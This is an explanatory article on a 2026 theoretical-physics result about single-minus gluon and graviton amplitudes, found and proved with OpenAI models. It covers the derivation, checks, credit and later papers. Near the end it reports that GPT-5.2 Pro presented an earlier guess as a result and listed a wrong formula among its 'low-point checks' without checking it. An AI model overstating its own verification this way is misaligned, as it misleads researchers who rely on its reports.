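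sg(x) × Θ(y/x) = ½ (sg x + sg y).

If x and y have the same sign, both sides equal that sign. If they don't, both sides are zero. With x = [m, m+1] and y = [1, 2…m], each of the n − 2 factors in V̄ becomes

½ (sgₘ,ₘ₊₁ + sg₁,₂…ₘ),

and their product is equation 39.

We can try this on the two sets of slopes in the table. For 0, 5 and 1, momentum conservation gives λ̃₁ = (−3, −6). The first factor has [23] = −5 and [12] = −6, and the second has [34] = 4 and [1, 23] = 3, so the amplitude is (−1) × 1 = −1. For 0, 5 and 4, λ̃₁ is (−3, −9). Here [34] is 1 but [1, 23] is −3, so the second factor is zero, and so is the amplitude.

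The three steps derive equation 39 without assuming it. A model with the recursion could therefore have derived the formula without working out small cases or guessing a pattern. We can't be sure the internal model did this without seeing its output, but if it did, its route was quite different from GPT-5.2 Pro's, which would make the agreement between them more convincing.

### The connection with causality

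Guevara and colleagues say that the proof uses ideas from time-ordered perturbation theory, a way of calculating amplitudes that keeps track of the order in which interactions happen. They also say that V = 0 can be read as a causality condition.

When plus gluons merge into a single line, the sum of the diagrams for generic momenta is simply

1 / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⋯⟨m−1, m⟩),

the Parke–Taylor denominator without the bracket that closes the circle. In the half-collinear regime all of these brackets are zero, and the fraction, with the right iε's, may no longer satisfy the rule for merging gluons. V is the size of the correction, which is a spike. In R₁ there is no correction for the outgoing gluons, so the simple fraction works even where its denominator vanishes.

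To calculate the spikes, the preprint extends an identity that the physicists had used for two terms. If a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ = 0, consider the sum of n terms in which term i has aᵢ in the numerator and all the factors b + iε except bᵢ + iε in the denominator. This sum is zero unless all the b's vanish. Where they do, it has a spike with the coefficient, up to a power of i,

Θ(a₁)⋯Θ(aₙ) − Θ(−a₁)⋯Θ(−aₙ).

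This is 1 if all the a's are positive, −1 if all are negative, and 0 otherwise.

The proof of this identity treats the b's as energies and switches to the corresponding times with a Fourier transform. Each 1/(b + iε) then becomes a step function, which is 1 before a certain moment and 0 after it. This is how the iε builds a direction of time into the calculation. The condition on the a's and b's adds one more variable, γ, which shifts moment i in proportion to aᵢ. Term i lacks one step function and has a spike in its place, and a spike is what one gets by differentiating a step. By the product rule, the n terms together are the derivative with respect to γ of a single product,

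Θ(γa₁ − t₁) ⋯ Θ(γaₙ − tₙ).

To integrate a derivative, we only need the values at the two ends. The product is 1 at very large positive γ only if all the a's are positive, and at very large negative γ only if they are all negative.

For the final amplitude, one of these ends gives V̄ and the other gives V. The signs of the brackets between neighbours determine which end gives which. Step 1 shows that the end giving V never contributes in R₁.

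In a footnote, the physicists compare this to the largest-time equation, which Martinus Veltman derived in the 1960s. In that equation, certain sums of diagrams cancel because one of the interactions has to be the latest, whatever their times. The physicists don't develop the comparison, but the logic is similar. The momenta in R₁ determine which cut has matching signs, but at least one always does, and that is enough to make V zero.

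According to the written introduction to Latent Space's episode, the model proved the gluon formula with "a technique unknown to the authors". In the episode itself, Lupsasca says something similar only about the later work on gravitons, where the model applied a theorem about graphs that surprised Guevara and Skinner. Whoever wrote the introduction may have mixed up the two projects.

### What the proof takes from the physicists

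The three steps prove only that equation 39 follows from the recursion. Whether the recursion gives the right amplitudes for gluons depends on the derivation in the preprint's appendix, which starts from the Berends–Giele rule for merging plus gluons.

Guevara and colleagues check there that their solution, built from blocks and preamplitudes, satisfies the rule. They substitute it into the right side and collect all the terms that belong to the same cutting. Each cutting gives back the fraction already in the solution, plus a correction that contains a V. The corrections for all the cuttings with at least two blocks add up to the preamplitude of the whole list, which is the one piece still missing. The recursion defines the preamplitudes so that this works. In the last part of the derivation, they make the final line massless and turn the fraction into V − V̄.

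If this derivation contains a mistake, equation 39 could be wrong for gluons even though all three steps are valid. The soft theorem and the other tests give some protection against this because they check properties of gluon amplitudes without assuming the recursion.

### How people checked it

Lupsasca told Latent Space that the proof in the preprint is "basically what came out of the AI". It takes up about a page, and the physicists call it a brief sketch. They spent a week on the solution and the paper, which included checking the calculations by hand, but the Harvard Gazette doesn't say how long the checking took.

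OpenAI reports that after the model produced its proof, the equation "was subsequently verified analytically" to solve the Berends–Giele recursion. The check used algebra and covered any number of gluons, whereas a computer test would have covered only particular momenta. But in their outline of the paper, the physicists describe the proof itself as verifying the guess directly with the recursion, so the later check may not have been a separate calculation. The four experts may have gone through the same argument by hand, line by line.

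That would still be a serious check, since the argument is short and each step is either right or wrong. Readers can also repeat it. The page's main omission is the weighted-variance identity, which takes a few lines to derive.

### What "formal proof" means here

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the internal model produced "a formal proof". Mathematicians and computer scientists often use this phrase for a proof written in a language such as Lean so that a program called a proof assistant can check each step. Neither the announcement nor the preprint mentions a proof assistant, and there doesn't seem to be a public Lean version of the proof. OpenAI apparently meant an ordinary mathematical derivation rather than a guess based on a pattern.

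Lupsasca discussed Lean on Latent Space, but only in general terms. He said that a year earlier he would have called formal verification very important. He later came to think it mattered less, because models had become good enough to reason through a proof in words, as two people would in conversation. By the time of the episode, he had partly changed his mind again, because a model can now attempt thousands of problems at once and return more proofs than people can easily check.

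The three steps would probably not be very hard to formalize in Lean, since they need only finite sums, signs and inequalities, but they are also the easiest part to check by hand. Formalizing the derivation of the recursion would be much harder, because it involves delta functions, the iε rule and the Feynman diagrams behind the Berends–Giele method.

*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, points out that a proof assistant such as Lean cannot guarantee that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For equation 39, someone would still have to check that the definitions of V, V̄ and the preamplitudes describe gluons. If the definition of V were missing its minus sign, Lean could still certify a proof, but the proof would be about a different quantity.

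## How much of the result is due to the AI?

The physicists asked the question, found the gap in the textbook argument and derived the recursion. The models found the short formula, equation 39, and proved it. Their proof starts from the physicists' recursion, so the result depends on both contributions.

| Step | Who did it | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a simple formula | Guevara, Skinner and Strominger | Latent Space, Harvard Gazette |
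| Finding the gap in the textbook argument | Guevara, Skinner and Strominger | Latent Space |
| Deriving the recursion | The physicists, probably Guevara above all | Latent Space |
| Formulas for three to six gluons | Guevara, by hand | Latent Space; OpenAI credits "the human authors" |
| Finding the region R₁ | GPT-5.2 Pro, in exchanges with the physicists | Latent Space |
| Simplifying the formulas in R₁ | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI, Latent Space |
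| General formula | GPT-5.2 Pro, then the internal model again | OpenAI, Latent Space |
| Proof | The internal model | Guevara and colleagues, OpenAI, Harvard Gazette |
| Checking | The physicists | OpenAI, Harvard Gazette |
| Writing the paper | The physicists, with a proof close to the model's own | Harvard Gazette, Latent Space |

The split roughly follows the layout of the preprint. Its first section and two appendices contain the gap, the recursion and the long formulas, and its second section contains R₁, the short formulas, equation 39 and the proof. After several hours of reading, Krys, who already knew more than half of the works in the bibliography, sorted the paper similarly into a human part, a mixed part and an "AI-only (?)" part. Krys added the question mark because OpenAI never released the transcripts.

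Of the contributions attributed here to humans, the recursion is the least certain. OpenAI credits the human authors only with the formulas for up to six gluons. But those formulas follow from the recursion, and Guevara had them before the sessions with GPT-5.2 Pro, so some version of the recursion almost certainly existed by then. Someone may still have tidied it up for the paper.

Lupsasca told Latent Space that the paper has two results. He credited the humans with understanding that the amplitude isn't zero, and said the simple formula "was done with the AI". The preprint's title states the human result. In the Harvard Gazette, he had called the work the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI, which may be a fair description of the formula but not of the whole paper.

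The preprint gives the models less credit than Lupsasca does. In one sentence, Guevara and colleagues credit GPT-5.2 Pro with the conjecture and the internal model with the proof. They introduce the short formulas by writing that "one may show" how the long ones simplify, and they don't mention that a model found R₁. Someone who read only the preprint would probably assume that the physicists simplified the formulas themselves and asked GPT-5.2 Pro only to extend the pattern.

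### Where the accounts differ

Guevara and colleagues call the prover "a new internal OpenAI model", but OpenAI calls it "an internal scaffolded version of GPT‑5.2". A scaffold is software around a model that might, for example, restart it when it stops, save its notes, or run several copies and compare their answers. Outsiders could in principle have built something similar if the prover was the public GPT-5.2 in a better scaffold, but not if OpenAI had trained a new model.

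Lupsasca's account suggests some extra training. He told Latent Space that the internal model was "extra strong at physics" and that part of his job was to make the models better at it. Both descriptions could be right if OpenAI trained a variant of GPT-5.2 further and then put it in a scaffold. Krys wondered about other possibilities. One was a variant trained purely to get right answers, without regard for whether it was safe or easy to talk to. Another was a group of models working in parallel, with a separate model to score their attempts and pick the best direction.

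The accounts also differ on what the internal model had to do. OpenAI and Lupsasca both say that it found the formula for itself. The Harvard Gazette reports only that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and that the internal model proved it correct, which sounds more like checking. But the article covers the twelve-hour run in a single sentence, so it may have left out that the internal model also found the formula.

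Accounts differ on when the problem was solved. According to the Harvard Gazette, Strominger visited OpenAI to pose the problem to its in-house model, but Lupsasca told Latent Space that the group had solved it before Strominger got off the plane. The two accounts are mostly compatible if Lupsasca meant that GPT-5.2 Pro had found the formula by then. The proof and the paper could then date from the visit, which would fit the preprint's acknowledgments, where Strominger thanks OpenAI for its hospitality and describes the project as completed there. It isn't clear whether the twelve-hour run came before or after he landed.

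The Harvard Gazette article is also slightly inaccurate. It describes Strominger as stuck on proving a conjecture about gluons, but the group had no formula to prove until GPT-5.2 Pro proposed one. It also dates the release of GPT-5.2 Pro to August 2025, when the new model was GPT-5. The article is a good source for what Strominger thought of the experience, but less reliable on which model did what.

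### What is missing from the record

Nearly everything known about the sessions comes from Lupsasca and his former doctoral adviser, Strominger. Lupsasca wrote the announcement for OpenAI and was also the guest on Latent Space, so those two sources don't independently confirm each other. On Hacker News, someone who claimed to be an author of the paper called the work collaborative but added that "GPT definitely solved the problem for us". The commenter was probably not Alfredo Guevara, because they also wrote that "Alfredo had derived" the complicated expression.

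Two of the five authors worked for OpenAI. Lupsasca lists the company before Vanderbilt in his affiliations, and Kevin Weil, the vice president in charge of its science programme, signed "on behalf of OpenAI". Weil studied particle physics before going into business. Guevara, Skinner and Strominger had no OpenAI affiliation, and the grants they acknowledge in the preprint come from public agencies, foundations and research institutes.

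The list of authors is weak evidence of how much the models contributed, because two OpenAI employees worked on the paper and the company would have appeared on it anyway. Several commenters on Hacker News still tried to judge the models' share of the credit from it. The list is alphabetical, but one commenter took Weil's place at the end as a sign of how little the physicists valued the AI. Others thought that the physicists would never have let OpenAI sign unless GPT-5.2 had contributed a lot, or that the credit was just marketing.

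OpenAI published the main chat for the later work on gravitons but not the chats for gluons, so outsiders can't see the prompts or tell how much the physicists steered the model. This matters most for R₁, because everything after it depends on the choice of that region. GPT-5.2 Pro may have suggested it after a general request to simplify the formula, or a physicist may have first suggested looking at one gluon that decays into the rest, in which case the model only carried out the physicist's idea. Lupsasca's recollection weakly supports the first possibility.

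Even a short hint can make a big difference. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, gives an example from First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems posed by mathematicians who had not yet published their solutions. For one problem, OpenAI's prompt told the model to try "a BSS barrier type argument", a particular method of proof. Anyone who saw only the finished solution would have credited the model with choosing the method.

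We also don't know how many attempts failed. Lupsasca mentioned "lots of different chats" but didn't say how many of them failed, and OpenAI hasn't reported how often it ran the internal model. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but it would help a physicist judge what to expect on the next problem. If the model succeeds in one run out of twenty, for example, a success will take twenty runs on average, or ten days at twelve hours each.

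A related worry is that OpenAI may have tried many problems and announced the one that worked. Lupsasca told Latent Space that he planned to invite a different physicist every month until something worked, which would produce this kind of selection. But Strominger was the first he invited, so this result didn't follow a long series of failed visits. OpenAI's staff may still have tried other problems by themselves.

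Finally, OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the proof cost. The run took twelve hours, but a hundred copies of the model working in parallel for that long would use a hundred times as much computing as one. Without that figure or a description of the scaffold, nobody can compare the run's cost with a postdoc's salary or tell whether a university group could have afforded it.

Lupsasca told Latent Space that the group deliberately left AI out of the abstract because they wanted the physics to stand on its own. He said that nobody today would want to read about MS-DOS and swapping floppy disks in a twenty-year-old paper that relied on a computer for a critical step. He admitted that they could have communicated the story better, but thought that his posts on X, a physicist's blog post and an article in The Economist had since cleared up much of it.

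This is a good reason to leave the details out of the preprint, because readers can check the proof without knowing where it came from. But it hardly justifies leaving them out altogether. OpenAI put "GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics" at the top of its announcement, and readers can't check that claim about the model without the transcripts. The chats could have gone into a separate file.

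### What others made of it

The harshest commenters on Hacker News said that leading experts had used GPT-5.2 as a calculator. One compared it to the optimization algorithm that helps land a SpaceX booster. The algorithm does the computing, but engineers worked out how to land the rocket.

The comparison with a calculator suits part of the work, such as the Python program that went through 5,000 possibilities, but it doesn't suit the rest very well. A calculator carries out a procedure its user has chosen, and the physicists had spent a year without finding one that worked. They also had no proof to give the internal model. Krys, who calls the calculator argument a "massive strawman", adds that a model's use of algebra software shouldn't count against it. Human physicists use the same software, and nobody thinks less of their results for it.

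Krys also answers a YouTube critic who thought the humans had made the discovery and the AI had just automated the laborious part. The critic had read OpenAI's announcement but not the paper. The announcement mentions R₁ only as "a special kinematic regime" and doesn't credit anyone with finding it.

Anthropic's roundup has the same gap. It credits the humans with finding the half-collinear regime and describes GPT-5.2's contribution as pattern recognition, as distinct from "the conceptual leap of knowing where to look". The physicists did find that regime, with some help from older papers, but by Lupsasca's account GPT-5.2 Pro chose where to look within it. The roundup does credit the model with a formula that the humans hadn't found on their own. Anthropic had no commercial reason to be generous to OpenAI, though it was relying on OpenAI's own description of events.

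Krys estimates having a less than 5% chance of producing the proof without strong help, and doubts that most other doctoral students in the field would do better. Krys thinks the proof would probably take a team of very experienced researchers.

We don't know how long the four physicists would have needed on their own, because by Lupsasca's account the group went straight from GPT-5.2 Pro's failure to the internal model. The published proof doesn't look that hard, since it takes only about a page given the recursion and R₁, but a finished proof usually looks easier than it was to find.

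Krys is more restrained about the simplification and thinks it shows the skills of a doctoral student, not superhuman ones. That is still a lot, because much of a doctorate in this field consists of such "grindwork".

OpenAI published comments by two physicists who weren't authors, and both were positive. Arkani-Hamed wrote about the search for simple formulas and whether computers could automate it, and didn't mention the proof. Guevara and colleagues thank him in the preprint for useful discussions, so he wasn't a complete outsider. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the preprint "clearly journal-level research" and a template for checking what language models produce. He praised physicists and models working together, which doesn't help much with dividing the credit between them. Craig was a visiting scientist at OpenAI by November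 2026, according to the company's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, though that doesn't mean he had any such connection in February.

Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that at one point he had felt he was working with a creative person and not just a machine "crunching through stuff", though he added that this was "all psychological". His impression is still informative because earlier versions of ChatGPT had not impressed him, but we can't use it to determine which collaborator had a particular idea.

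### Could a model have found the gap?

The gap in the textbook argument is the clearest human contribution. On Latent Space, Lupsasca said that a competent physicist can pick up any tool, while a great one knows which question to ask, and that the models didn't quite have that second ability yet. (He had also asked GPT Pro for the three best follow-up questions to one of the group's papers, and it had given the same three that he would have chosen. But suggesting the next step from a finished paper is easier than doubting a result that everyone accepts.)

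Krys tested whether a model could have spotted the gap, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because Krys didn't have access to GPT-5.2 Pro. Krys turned web search off so that the model couldn't look up the preprint, which was only about a month old. Krys ran each of three prompts three or four times and read the summaries of the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

All three prompts described the standard argument, which counts how many polarization vectors can pair with momenta. The mildest prompt asked whether the argument always holds or has exceptions. Claude replied that the amplitudes are non-zero once one includes loops, and that more elegant proofs exist. Both points are true, but neither concerns special momenta. Krys admits that a person would probably have given much the same answer.

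In the next prompt, Claude was told that someone had recently discovered a flaw and was asked to find it. Claude spent much longer on this prompt and considered many technical subtleties, including the choice of gauge and how loop integrals are regularized, but it never found the flaw. Krys still thought the search was better than an expert could have done in a day.

The last prompt told Claude that the argument fails in a specific kinematic regime. It asked for the exact configuration of momenta and the numbers of time and space dimensions, written as (x, y), and gave ordinary spacetime, (1, 3), as an example. This time, Claude quickly found the half-collinear regime and Klein space in every run, by the same reasoning as the physicists. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, found the gap too. Krys would have had less than a 50% chance of finding it from the same prompt, even while working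 on amplitudes every day.

That hint was strong. Without ordinary spacetime, the only combinations left for four dimensions are (2, 2) and (0, 4), apart from swapping the names of time and space. With no time dimension, the squares of a massless particle's four momentum components would have to add up to zero, so its momentum would be zero. That leaves (2, 2), which is Klein space. The regime isn't hard to find either if one knows that the problem lies in the momenta. The argument depends on a single choice, q = λ(1), so one only has to check when that choice makes a polarization vector infinite.

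So the test shows that a publicly available model in early 2026 could follow the reasoning once someone had told it what kind of exception to look for. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model could have found the gap unprompted. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a 41% chance of failing four times in a row, so a few failures can't show that Claude would never have found it. OpenAI could have run the mildest prompt a thousand times, but then someone would have had to choose this textbook result to question and pick the one useful objection out of a thousand answers.

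The test also covers only the first step. Krys didn't ask Claude to calculate the amplitude in the half-collinear regime, where Guevara did most of his work.

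## Has the formula held up, and what does it mean for physics?

The formula has held up so far. Three later papers use the gluon result, and none reports an error in it. Together they recalculate the amplitude for three and four gluons and part of it for five. No experiment can measure the amplitude, because colliders work in ordinary spacetime, where it is still zero at tree level. Theorists are interested in it mainly for what it might explain about a simpler relative of Yang–Mills theory.

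### What others have recalculated

In March 2026, four physicists at Queen Mary University of London extended the result to N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, in which supersymmetry gives each gluon partners with spin ½ and spin 0. *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* combines the amplitudes for gluons and their partners into one expression. The same stripped amplitude appears in all of them, whichever gluon has minus helicity. For three particles, the expression matches a known one. For four or more, the group took the stripped amplitude from Guevara and colleagues instead of recalculating it, so the agreement between the two papers isn't evidence that the formula is correct.

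The group also proved that the new amplitudes respect dual superconformal symmetry, a hidden symmetry of the N=4 theory. This result is new and holds for any number of particles, but it is a weak test of the formula. The proof relies on the symmetry leaving each sign in the stripped amplitude unchanged, so it would also work for a wrong combination of the same signs.

A more useful check came in April. Serrani and Skvortsov (2026), in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, started from self-dual Yang–Mills theory, which has the same single-minus tree amplitudes as the full theory. They calculated the three- and four-gluon amplitudes without the physicists' recursion, by replacing the factor 1/(p² + iε) on each internal line with its spike at p² = 0. For four gluons, two diagrams contribute, and they give

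sg₁₂ sg₃₄ and sg₂₃ sg₄₁.

Their sum is the four-gluon formula without the factor of ½, which Serrani and Skvortsov drop along with other constants.

These products also give the spikes a physical meaning. At p² = 0 the internal gluon is massless, like a free gluon, so the diagram splits into two separate three-gluon processes, with stripped amplitudes sg₁₂ and sg₃₄. The diagram contributes their product.

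For five gluons, Serrani and Skvortsov worked out only one of the five diagrams that have three-gluon vertices alone. The result is one of the eight terms in Guevara's long formula. The other four diagrams are rotations of the first, so we can get their contributions by rotating the labels and using momentum conservation:

| Internal lines carry the momenta of | Product of signs |
|---|---|
| 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 | sg₂₃ sg₄₅ sg₁,₂₃ |
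| 3 + 4 and 5 + 1 | sg₃₄ sg₅₁ sg₂,₃₄ |
| 4 + 5 and 1 + 2 | sg₄₅ sg₁₂ sg₁₂,₃ |
| 5 + 1 and 2 + 3 | sg₅₁ sg₂₃ sg₂₃,₄ |
| 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 | sg₁₂ sg₃₄ sg₁₂,₃₄ |

All five products appear in the long formula with the right sign. They can't be the whole answer, because five numbers that are each +1 or −1 have an odd sum, and a quarter of an odd number is never an integer. The three remaining terms in the formula must come from contributions in which some internal line is not replaced by its spike. Serrani and Skvortsov mention these contributions but don't calculate them. For more gluons, they use the stripped amplitude from the February preprint.

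The third calculation, from *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (Heuveline, Ruzziconi and colleagues, August 2026), is set in anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime with a boundary. Only momentum along the boundary is conserved there. Quantities measured on the boundary contain a term proportional to 1/E, where E is the sum of the lengths of the gluons' boundary momenta. When E is zero, momentum in the remaining direction is conserved too, and the coefficient of 1/E is the amplitude in flat spacetime.

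For three gluons, this gives the known amplitude. For four, Heuveline and colleagues have to add the usual iε, and they then recover the amplitude of Guevara and colleagues, up to an overall factor. Their derivation is separate, but it isn't an outside check, because Strominger, one of the four authors, lists OpenAI among his affiliations, and the group used OpenAI's models at several stages.

These calculations mostly check the human part of the work, because they test the recursion and not the proof that starts from it. They agree with the recursion in the cases they cover, but a mistake that first appeared at six gluons would not have shown up in any of the three papers. The only evidence against such a mistake is the physicists' own derivation and their consistency checks, such as the soft theorem.

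### Publication and the missing formula

The gluon paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal yet. In the current version of their paper, Serrani and Skvortsov cite the N=4 paper as published in the October 2026 volume of the *Journal of High Energy Physics*, but the gluon paper and its graviton sequel only as preprints. Bibliographies can be out of date, so this is indirect evidence. None of the three later papers mentions a correction to the formula.

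In February, Guevara and colleagues promised a longer general formula for momenta outside R₁, which would "appear elsewhere" along with the details of their consistency checks. It does not seem to have been published yet, and Serrani and Skvortsov still cite the February preprint for the stripped amplitude. The extensions to gravitons and supersymmetric theories, which Guevara and colleagues also announced, came out within about six weeks, the supersymmetric one from the Queen Mary group. Physicists can still calculate the amplitude outside R₁ from the recursion, one number of gluons at a time.

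The physicists think a better choice of variables might give a simpler expression than equation 39, possibly one that also works outside R₁.

### Why no collider measures this amplitude

In the ordinary spacetime of a collider, half-collinear gluons are parallel and all their square brackets vanish, so they have no signs for the formula to use. The Queen Mary group state in the N=4 paper that the new amplitudes do not themselves contribute to cross sections, the quantities experimenters use to predict how often a given outcome will occur.

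Even in Klein space, the formula covers very little. For ten gluons to be half-collinear, seven independent quantities must be exactly zero in addition to momentum conservation, and randomly chosen momenta would never make even one of them zero. Even for half-collinear momenta, equation 39 holds only in R₁ and the similar regions reached by rotating the labels. It does not cover processes with two incoming and three outgoing gluons, such as the one whose five momenta point to the tips of a star.

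The textbook argument still holds for generic momenta, so physicists are still right to set the single-minus tree amplitude to zero when predicting jets. Loops make this amplitude non-zero in ordinary spacetime, but their effect is small. Probabilities depend on the squared size of the total amplitude, and because the tree-level part is zero, the loop contribution enters only as its own square.

The case of complex momenta is less settled. In their footnote, Guevara and colleagues describe as a belief what the preprint's abstract states as fact. The Queen Mary group point out that for complex momenta physicists normally drop the iε and treat a tree amplitude as a function that is smooth except where a denominator vanishes. Treated this way, the single-minus amplitude is exactly zero, and the spikes appear only when the momenta are real.

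One can also define delta functions suited to complex numbers. The group expect that using these would turn every sign in the stripped amplitude into a fixed +1 or −1. The amplitude would then have a single value, −1, 0 or 1, throughout the half-collinear regime, and the chambers would disappear. The group list the complex counterpart of the stripped amplitude as an open question.

### Are the spikes an artefact?

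The iε is a mathematical device that physicists can ignore in most tree-level calculations. The single-minus amplitude is zero wherever the iε doesn't matter, so one could suspect that its nonzero values come from the device and have nothing to do with gluons.

The reply in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* is that tree amplitudes generally contain such terms. Each internal line contributes a factor of the form

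1/(x + iε) = 1/x − (i/2) δ(x),

where 1/x stands for the ordinary fraction away from x = 0 and δ(x) has area 2π as before. Every tree amplitude built from such factors can therefore have a part made of fractions and a part made of spikes. The two-minus amplitudes also have spikes when the gluons are half-collinear. Nobody notices them because the Parke–Taylor fraction is there for all other momenta, and physicists quote only the fraction. For single-minus amplitudes the fractions cancel and the spikes are all that is left. Someone who wants to discard them here would have to discard them everywhere.

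This also helps explain why physicists overlooked the amplitudes for so long. The BCFW recursion builds larger tree amplitudes from three-gluon ones. It shifts two of the momenta by a complex amount and relies on the particular shifts at which an internal line becomes massless. Half-collinear gluons always add up to a massless momentum, so the internal lines are massless for every shift and no particular shifts stand out. The recursion reconstructs only the fractions. A newer method, which writes amplitudes as integrals over a geometric space called a Grassmannian, comes closer. The Queen Mary group found that it reproduces the delta functions and the factors in front of them, but not the stripped amplitude.

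The reply works if one accepts the standard iε rule. Serrani and Skvortsov show that the amplitude depends on the choice of rule. They multiply the spike on each internal line by a function α, which is 1 for the standard rule. This multiplies each of the two terms in the four-gluon amplitude by the α of its internal line. Replacing +iε with −iε makes α equal to −1, so the amplitude changes sign. Averaging the two rules makes α equal to 0, so the amplitude vanishes.

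In ordinary spacetime, a good reason to prefer +iε is that it makes waves of positive energy travel forward in time. In Klein space the sign of an energy can depend on the frame, so this reason doesn't carry over directly. Guevara and colleagues use the standard rule throughout and note that others have considered different ones for Klein space. We can't decide the matter from the AdS calculation either, because Heuveline and colleagues also put the iε in by hand. The spikes follow from the usual Feynman rules, but how much we can learn from them about gluons depends on whether those rules are right for a spacetime with two times, which the three later papers don't settle.

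### The puzzle of self-dual Yang–Mills theory

An amplitude can be useful to theorists even if no experiment could measure it. The Queen Mary group offer the three-gluon amplitude as a precedent. Like the new amplitudes, it vanishes for real momenta in ordinary spacetime, yet the BCFW recursion builds all the measurable tree amplitudes from it. Nobody has yet built anything comparable from the new amplitudes, and Guevara and colleagues write that the amplitudes' role in Yang–Mills theory "remains to be understood".

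Their most specific suggestion concerns self-dual Yang–Mills theory, which keeps only the fields whose electric and magnetic parts match in a particular way. Every such field also solves the equations of the full theory. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have known how to construct large families of these fields, many of which are very complicated.

The sum of all tree diagrams should reproduce these solutions. A classical field equation describes how waves combine into new waves, and each tree diagram represents one sequence of such combinations. But in self-dual Yang–Mills theory, the tree amplitudes were thought to vanish for four or more gluons. Guevara and colleagues doubt that the three-gluon amplitude alone could account for such a rich set of solutions, and they suggest that the single-minus amplitudes "potentially" resolve the tension.

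The August paper supports part of this. Heuveline and colleagues define the self-dual theory in anti-de Sitter space by starting from full Yang–Mills theory and adjusting its couplings until only self-dual fields remain. They then check every combination of helicities for up to four gluons. Only the single-minus combination has the 1/E term that leads to an amplitude in flat spacetime. So the new amplitudes do belong to the self-dual theory, at least for three and four gluons.

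To resolve the tension, someone would still have to take a known classical solution, such as one from the 1970s, and show that the single-minus amplitudes account for what the three-gluon amplitude leaves out. Heuveline and colleagues don't attempt this, and neither do the other two groups.

It is also debatable how serious the tension was. When plus gluons merge into a line that isn't massless, the sum of the tree diagrams is not zero for generic momenta, and the theory's equation of motion generates these sums. They seemed to vanish only when the final line was massless too, as it must be for an outgoing particle. A field can be complicated while waves pass through one another and simple again afterwards, so rich solutions don't by themselves require non-zero amplitudes.

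Serrani and Skvortsov report more concrete progress on a related puzzle in chiral higher-spin gravity, a hypothetical self-dual theory with massless particles of every spin. In 2022, Dmitry Ponomarev used the theory's symmetry to calculate what its amplitudes should look like. His expressions were non-zero, with spikes where the momenta align, even though all the theory's tree amplitudes with more than three particles appeared to be zero.

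Serrani and Skvortsov show that the tree amplitudes of any self-dual theory are sums of the single-minus gluon amplitudes, each multiplied by a factor specific to that theory. If the gluon amplitudes are non-zero, the others can be too. When they add up the amplitudes of chiral higher-spin gravity over all spins, they get Ponomarev's expressions multiplied by an extra factor, the stripped amplitude for gluons. They say that someone still has to find a scheme in which the amplitudes and his expressions agree.

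The Queen Mary group ask whether the spikes affect the one-loop amplitudes with zero or one minus gluon. Those amplitudes are non-zero for ordinary momenta, so an effect there would connect the formula to the spacetime in which colliders operate. Nobody has found such an effect yet.

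## Did the same way of working succeed on later problems?

The approach worked again on gravitons. On 4 March 2026, nearly three weeks after the gluon preprint, the same authors published a product formula for single-minus graviton amplitudes, and this time OpenAI released the main chat. Later that year, Anthropic's Claude calculated an amplitude with more loops than anyone had managed before, and Nathaniel Craig used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a much older problem, how to define the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid.

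### From gluons to gravitons

Two things change in the recursion. Gravitons have no colour, so their amplitudes have no cyclic ordering, and one has to split a set of gravitons into two groups in every possible way. The square bracket also appears squared:

F(S) = 1/(P² + iε) × sum over splits of S into A and B of [A, B]² F(A) F(B).

For gluons, the sizes of the brackets dropped out, leaving only their signs. For gravitons, one extra power of each bracket remains, and multiplying it by the bracket's sign gives the bracket's absolute value. The stripped amplitude for three gravitons is therefore |[12]|, compared with sg₁₂ for three gluons.

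The functions V and V̄ change too. For gluons, they compare two brackets at every cut in an ordered row. Gravitons have no order, so the functions instead sum over trees that connect them all. Each graviton is a point in these trees, not a line as in a Feynman diagram. Removing a line from a tree splits the gravitons into two groups. V̄ includes a tree only if, for every line, the bracket of the two groups has the same sign as the bracket of the line's two ends. V includes a tree only if the signs are opposite for every line. Each included tree contributes the product of the sizes of the brackets along its lines.

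Three points can be connected by three different trees, four points by 16, and nine points, which is what ten gravitons need, by 4,782,969.

### Eleven answers in five hours

The transcript that OpenAI (2026) published begins with the full source text of the gluon paper and an instruction to study its two appendices. The second prompt is a request for GPT-5.2 Pro to generalize the paper to gravity. It includes the new recursion, a version of Weinberg's soft theorem, and the statements that "the manipulations are the same" and that the model is a brilliant theoretical physicist.

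Most of the later prompts are only a line or two long. Three of them, such as "go ahead" and "yes please do that", only accept a next step the model proposed. The model worked for 17 to 37 minutes on each of eleven answers, or about five hours and nine minutes in total.

Its first guess was wrong. In the second answer, the model proposed adding up all the trees without any conditions on the signs, and it said clearly that this was a guess. In the third answer, it presented the same formula as a result. The formula looks plausible, since it treats all gravitons alike and satisfies the soft theorem as the prompt had stated it. But for three gravitons it gives

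|[12]| |[13]| + |[12]| |[23]| + |[13]| |[23]|,

which momentum conservation turns into 3[12]². The right answer is |[12]|. The model listed the wrong expression among its "low-point checks" without comparing it with the known amplitude.

The model then offered to continue in the decay region, the graviton version of R₁. The next prompt was to calculate the general case first, which was probably the most useful intervention in the chat. Over the next three answers, the model derived the general recursion, checked one step in detail, and worked out examples, which now included the correct |[12]|. It also found that the soft theorem in the prompt was missing a factor of ½. At the end of its seventh answer, it withdrew the guess as a general formula for the decay region.

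### One graviton on the other side

In that seventh answer the model also proved that V is zero in the decay region. It labelled the incoming minus graviton n and adapted the gluon proof, using the identity

sum over lines of Ω_A Ω_B (z̃_A − z̃_B)(z̃ᵤ − z̃ᵥ) = sum over pairs of ωᵢ ωⱼ (z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ)².

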